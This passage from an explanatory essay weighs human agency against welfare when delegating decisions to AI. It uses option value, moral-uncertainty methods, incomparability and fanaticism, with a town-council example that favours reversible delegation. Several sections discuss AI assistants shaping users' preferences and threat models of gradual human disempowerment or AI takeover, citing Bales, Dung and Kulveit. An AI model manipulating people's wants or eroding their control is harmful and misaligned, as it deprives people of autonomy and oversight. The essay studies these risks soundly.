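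Perrier uses the function to revise the theorem that ideal competitive markets reach a result where nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off. The theorem still holds if everything that affects people's autonomy has a price or is assigned or protected by law. It can fail if a company sells a cheap service while shaping what its customers want, because no price reflects that influence. Perrier argues that even if people who care about autonomy take it into account when they buy things, their purchases can't fully reveal what they have lost, because autonomy also affects how people come to want things.

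The function doesn't specify how much welfare falls when autonomy does. Suppose a woman's welfare equals her goods plus 20 times an autonomy score between 0 and 1. An assistant that adds 12 to her goods but lowers her score from 1 to 0.5 leaves her 2 units better off. If the multiplier were 30, she would be 3 units worse off. Perrier's approach assumes that both kinds of value can be measured on a single scale, but it doesn't set the multiplier. It also excludes some of the hardest trade-offs. Its comparisons hold legally protected rights fixed, so they can't show whether a society should give one up.

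Other writers treat agency as a constraint that no gain in welfare can outweigh. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* comes close to this view when it calls agency a "necessary requirement" for human well-being and allows an infinite penalty for losing any of it. But something can be necessary for well-being even if small losses of it are acceptable. Food is necessary, for example, but it can be reasonable to skip lunch to finish a painting. Forbidding every loss of agency makes sense only if each small part of it matters as much as having any at all.

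A constraint is more plausible if it protects only a minimum, as Nussbaum's list of capabilities does, or if it forbids people to take agency from others but lets them give up some of their own. The first version offers little guidance about the retired man, who is probably well above any minimum. The second would forbid a company to trick him into depending on its assistant, but would allow it to plan his weekends if he freely asked it to.

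A third approach counts the permanent loss of humanity's agency as an existential catastrophe. Bales quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers extinction and anything else that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition is similar: the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe in reasonable comfort. Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an existential risk of this kind. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will disempower humanity by 2100 and says this conclusion has "immense moral and prudential significance".

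This approach assumes that the loss would be permanent and that people would otherwise have made something good of the future. Agency matters largely as a means to that future under this approach. If AI systems took over and built a wonderful civilisation, Bostrom's definition wouldn't clearly count this as a catastrophe, because it refers to intelligent life and not specifically to people. The approach also makes small probabilities matter a lot. If a good future is worth a million units, a decision that raises the probability of permanently losing it by one in 10,000 has an expected loss of 100 units.

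Bales describes the forms that disempowerment could take but mostly doesn't judge how good or bad they would be. In his notes, he gives some reasons why this is difficult. It matters whether a cruel dictator or a democracy loses control of society. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might even be fair for them to have more influence. But that wouldn't mean people should create them, because the arrangement could be fair once they existed even if creating them was undesirable.

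Leaving values aside lets people with different moral views agree on what could happen. But Bales's description isn't entirely neutral, since he defines domination as *illegitimate* power and acknowledges using terms that carry some evaluation. Anyone deciding whether to delegate something to AI will also need a value for the loss or a way to choose without one.

### The value of being able to change one's mind

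Suppose a town council can hand its planning decisions to an AI. There is a 90% chance that the AI is good, in which case the town gains 10 units a year, and a 10% chance that it is bad, in which case the town loses 60 units a year. The council can't tell which until one year has passed.

| | If the AI is good | If the AI is bad | Average over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
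| Delegate irrevocably | +100 | −600 | 30 |
| Delegate, and take decisions back if the AI is bad | +100 | −60 | 84 |

Being able to take the decisions back is worth 84 − 30 = 54 units, so the council should be willing to pay up to 5.4 units a year to keep staff who could do the planning themselves. If it did learn after a year that the AI was good, it could then stop paying for them. But companies keep changing their AI systems, so a real council would have reason to keep its planners for longer.

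Economists call this benefit option value, or sometimes quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older concept. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), one of them restates it as a difference between two averages:

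Option value = E[max B] − max E[B]

B is the later benefit of each choice, and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. E[max B] is the average result if people find out the truth before choosing. For the council, this is 81 over the remaining nine years, because the council gains 90 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise takes the decisions back. Max E[B] is the best average result if people have to choose without finding out the truth, which for the council is 9 × 3 = 27. The difference is again 54.

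Option value can't be negative, because people who learn something can always stick to their original plan. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a council that cared only about average results would still pay for its planners. But the council would overlook this value if it replaced the uncertain benefits with their average, as Fisher admits he and generations of other analysts had done.

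Option value can favour trying AI as well as being cautious about it. If the chance of a bad AI were 20%, irrevocable delegation would lose 40 units on average, so the council should refuse it. But delegation that the council could reverse would still gain 68 units on average.

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, this kind of value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. If the council discovered the truth only after five years, reversible delegation would be worth 60, and keeping the planners would be worth at most 3 a year. If the council had a 50% chance of noticing a bad AI after one year and otherwise never noticed, keeping the planners would be worth 2.7 a year. The need to learn in time is a serious limitation for gradual disempowerment, because its harms may appear only after the people who could have taken over have retired. Spending money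 on inspecting the AI's decisions would make the planners more valuable, because the council would be more likely to notice a bad AI while they could still take over.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. The OECD observes that a forest may grow back after farmers clear it, though with different plants and animals. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in one sense, because time moves only forward. The council could take back its powers after a bad year but couldn't easily remove the houses the AI had allowed on a flood plain. In practice, people need to ask how much it would cost to restore what they had and how much harm would remain.

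Waiting can cause irreversible losses too. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may lead to unrecoverable spending, but waiting may allow irreversible warming. Patients could die if a hospital waited ten years for perfect evidence about an AI that detects cancer. Reversible delegation partly avoids this dilemma because people get the benefits while they learn.

The few estimates of option value that the OECD discusses vary widely. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay. Neither result can be transferred to AI, but together they suggest the council shouldn't assume its option is worth either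 a lot or a little.

### When people don't know what they will want

The council is unsure how well the AI works. People can also be unsure what they will want later, which gives them another reason to keep options open. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied choices between menus from which a person will later pick something. Someone with a preference for flexibility never thinks adding options makes a menu worse, and may prefer a menu with two options to a menu with either one alone. Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

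Suppose that before he had an assistant, the retired man was equally likely to want to garden or fish next year. His favourite would be worth 10 to him and the other 2. If he could only garden or only fish, he would get 6 on average. If he could do either, he would always get 10. Keeping the second option was therefore worth 4.

Now suppose the assistant makes him 95% likely to prefer gardening. Gardening alone is then worth 9.6 on average and having both options is still worth 10, so keeping up his fishing is worth only 0.4. The assistant has reduced the value of that option by making his preferences more predictable. Like the price he puts on planning his own Saturdays, this measure can fall because of the influence it is meant to detect. He should therefore value his options by the tastes he might have had without the assistant, although these are hard to know.

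More options aren't always better. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to include people who sometimes prefer to limit their own later choices. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, wanted fewer options because she expected to be tempted. A rule that assistants must never close off an option would stop her from using hers this way.

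### Averaging over moral views

Suppose the council now knows exactly what the AI will do but not how much the town's self-government matters. It has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.6 in a welfare view, on which delegating the decisions is 10 units better than keeping them, and 0.4 in an autonomy view, on which delegating is 20 units worse.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that people should treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts, at least when the views can be compared. They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness", which is the strength of the reasons for an option, averaged across moral views and weighted by credence in each. Delegating scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 and keeping its decisions scores 0, so the council should keep them.

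Their best argument for this method is an example about Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens count as persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about the facts, such as what chickens can experience, or about which experiences make something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding what to eat. The same is true of someone who wonders whether she will lose anything important if an assistant writes her letters.

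Keeping a decision can be wrong, just as delegating it can. If the AI would stop the council from building houses on the flood plain, refusing its help could lead to deaths. The council therefore can't skip the calculation, as some people might want, by arguing that delegating could be wrong while keeping the decisions is always permissible. MacAskill and colleagues reject a similar argument, that anyone who thinks there might be a strong duty to give to the poor must give. They reply that giving is slightly wrong on some views, so it matters how likely each view is and how much is at stake.

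### How many units of welfare equal one of autonomy

The score of −2 depends on the autonomy view's units being the same size as the welfare view's. If they were half the size, delegating would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = +2, and the council should delegate. We can't tell from the autonomy view alone which size is correct, because halving all its numbers preserves its ranking of the options and the relative distances between them.

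Finding a case on which two views agree does not always fix the exchange rate between their units. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to people who are worse off. Both views agree that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug gives each of two people nine more years, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If both people have lived 16 years, saving each one adds 9 units on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale. If they have lived 64 years, saving each one still adds 9 utilitarian units but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units. Treating the two views' values as equal therefore makes a prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the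 second.

For views that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling the scores so that each view has the same variance, and therefore equal influence. Variance measures how spread out scores are, as the average squared distance from their mean. On the welfare view, the council's options score 10 and 0, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. On the autonomy view, they score −20 and 0, with a mean of −10 and a variance of 100. Halving the autonomy view's scores reduces its variance to 25, so delegating scores +2 overall and is again the better option.

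Giving each view equal variance has an awkward result when there are only two options: it always favors the option preferred by the more probable view, however large the stakes are on the other view. MacAskill and colleagues would reply that if two views really can't be compared, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one of them. That reply is consistent, but many people think they can make at least rough comparisons. Losing all control over one's life seems a bigger loss than waiting an extra week for a building permit, even to someone who couldn't say how much bigger.

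The result can also change when the council adds an option it would never choose. Suppose it could smash all its computers, which scores −30 on the welfare view and 0 on the autonomy view. This makes the welfare view's scores much more spread out, so equalising the variances shrinks them relative to the autonomy view's. Delegating then scores about −8 in the welfare view's units, so the council should keep making its own decisions.

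MacAskill and colleagues recognise this problem and consider it reasonable to reject their method because of it. Calculating the variance over all conceivable options would avoid the problem, but nobody knows how to do that in practice, so they tentatively prefer to use only the available options. Variance is therefore a fairly weak basis for a decision about agency, because a company that wanted approval for its AI could influence the result by choosing which alternatives to list.

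### When neither option is better

Perhaps the council is looking for an exchange rate that doesn't exist. The philosopher Joseph Raz considered someone choosing between a career as a clarinettist and one as a philosopher. It may be that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the clarinettist would make that career better, but it may not. Raz called such options incommensurable. Ruth Chang prefers to call some of them "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for options to compare, besides better, worse and equal.

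Agency and welfare may not be fully comparable. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish mild incomparability, where only some trade-offs between two values have an answer, from radical incomparability, where none do. The mild version seems right for most choices about AI. Letting AI check one's spelling to gain an hour of free time is clearly worthwhile, while letting it run one's whole life for the same gain clearly isn't. But there may be no fact about whether the retired man's better Saturdays were worth more or less than the variety he lost.

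People can still make some decisions under mild incomparability. MacAskill and colleagues suggest trying every reasonable way of filling in the missing comparisons, and ranking one option above another if it scores higher under all of them. Suppose the autonomy view's score for delegating could reasonably be anything from −5 to −25. Delegating would then score between +4 and −4, so it would be neither better nor worse than keeping the decisions. The council wouldn't be irrational to choose either option.

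Radical incomparability, the view that no gain in welfare can ever be compared with a loss of agency, is a harder problem. If it were true, almost every use of AI would lack a verdict, and even a small credence in it might leave the council without a verdict on any decision. MacAskill and colleagues respond by filling in the missing comparisons and giving each resulting version of the view the same variance as the other views, so that a tiny credence no longer blocks every verdict. This response relies on their variance method, but radical incomparability isn't very plausible anyway, since people readily trade a little control for a great deal of help.

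### Constraints and very small risks

Constraints face these difficulties too, even though they need no exchange rate, because almost everything people do carries some risk of breaking them. For example, a rule might forbid permanently taking away a person's agency. A surgeon who operates on a painful hip runs a small risk of leaving the patient with severe brain damage, so if the rule forbids any risk of this, it forbids most surgery.

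The rule could instead forbid only risks above a threshold, such as 1%. But then it permits two actions that each carry a risk of 0.6%, although their combined risk is about 1.2%. With AI, small risks add up quickly. If each conversation with an assistant had a one-in-a-million chance of permanently damaging someone's ability to run their own life, no single conversation would come near the threshold, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would harm about 100 people daily.

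Applying the threshold to a company's whole service would be more sensible, but someone would then have to decide what counts as one service and how large the threshold should be for so many people. A defender could also treat permanent loss of agency as extremely bad rather than absolutely forbidden. That gives reasonable answers about small risks, but it brings back the problem of exchange rates.

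Absolute constraints also cause trouble for people who are unsure about them. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying is 9.99 units better than not lying. His remaining 1% is in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong, so one might assign it a value of minus infinity. Since 1% of infinity is still infinite, Doug would have to let ten people die because of a view he considers almost certainly false.

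The method then can't rank Doug's options, because he should also have some credence in a view that absolutely forbids letting people die, and so each option scores minus infinity on at least one view. The same would happen with AI, because someone who thinks it might be absolutely wrong to give AI control over people's lives should also admit that it might be absolutely wrong to deny a paralysed woman an AI system that is her only means of communicating.

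MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an absolute view might rank actions without measuring how much worse one is than another. People could then give the view a vote in proportion to their credence in it, and it wouldn't overwhelm the other views. This is probably the best way to include a constraint among other views. Defenders of an absolute prohibition will object that this makes it one vote among many, but anyone who is unsure of the prohibition has to weigh it against other views in some way.

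### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Large enough finite values can cause almost the same problem. Suppose the council values humanity's future at a billion units and sees a one-in-a-million chance that delegating its planning will contribute to a permanent loss of human control. The expected loss is 1,000 units, far more than the 84 it would gain from reversible delegation. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, because remote possibilities determine the decision.

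But remote possibilities exist on both sides. If there were a two-in-a-million chance that experience with the planning AI would help people *prevent* such a loss, delegating would come out 1,000 units ahead. Nobody can estimate either chance well enough to tell which is larger. If a method lets these chances decide the comparison, its answer will change with every small adjustment to the estimates.

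MacAskill and colleagues point out that the same problem arises without moral uncertainty, for example when someone considers going to church because of a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven. They think no solution is wholly satisfactory. The standard one limits how good or bad anything can be, but this can make a decision depend strangely on what has already happened.

The objection has no force against writers such as Dung or Bensinger and colleagues, who think that the chance of losing control is large. If they were right, ordinary concern for human life would be enough to conclude that the risk was unacceptable, without any extreme method. A critic has to challenge their estimates, as Bales does when he calls the arguments speculative. The objection is much stronger against someone who accepts that the chance is tiny but still insists that the size of the future is enough to make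 the risk unacceptable.

### What holds on every reasonable method

The methods give different answers about permanent delegation, but their answers are much closer when reversible delegation is also possible. Suppose keeping planners on staff takes away 2 of the town's 10 units, so reversible delegation scores +8 on the welfare view. Suppose also that it scores −2 on the autonomy view, because the council can take its decisions back whenever it wants. Keeping all the decisions still scores 0.

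| How the council compares the two views | Delegate irrevocably | Delegate reversibly |
|---|---|---|
| Units as first stated | −2 | +4 |
| Autonomy view's units halved | +2 | +4.4 |
| Variance equalised over all three options | +2.2 | +4.4 |

Reversible delegation comes out best each time. This holds if the autonomy view's units are anywhere from just over one sixth to just under six times the size first stated, so the council needs only a rough idea of the exchange rate. Reversible delegation also comes out best throughout the range that Raz's kind of incomparability allowed, as long as it still counts as a tenth as bad on the autonomy view. A constraint against permanent loss would permit it too, unless the constraint forbids even the slightest risk. The existential approach would also permit it, because an arrangement that people can really undo isn't a permanent loss. If tiny chances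 of vast losses decide the matter, there is no stable answer for this or any other option.

The numbers are invented, and keeping delegation reversible can use up too much of its benefit. If keeping planners used up 9 of the 10 units, reversible delegation would score −0.2 with the original units, and the council would do better not to delegate. But the general conclusion is robust. When a reversible arrangement provides most of the benefits of a permanent one, people should choose the reversible one whether they care mainly about welfare or about autonomy.

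All the methods also readily accept some delegation, such as a weekend sailor's reliance on GPS. People clearly shouldn't give up something permanently for a trivial convenience they could get without doing so. The methods seriously disagree when a permanent arrangement offers large benefits that no reversible one can match. The answer then depends on the exchange rate between those benefits and the permanent loss, and people who reach opposite conclusions may both be reasoning well.

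Keeping decisions reversible would also help people act on what they learn about values. If the councillors came to believe after a few years that self-government mattered more than they had thought, they could resume making decisions themselves. However, moral questions rarely get a clear answer after a year, and the AI might influence the answer people reach. Councillors who had learned from the AI what good planning is would probably judge its plans excellent. They might keep their planners, their legal powers and their right to vote the AI out, but never find a reason to use them. In the earlier example, reversible delegation would then be worth at most the 30 units that irrevocable delegation is worth, minus what the town paid its planners.
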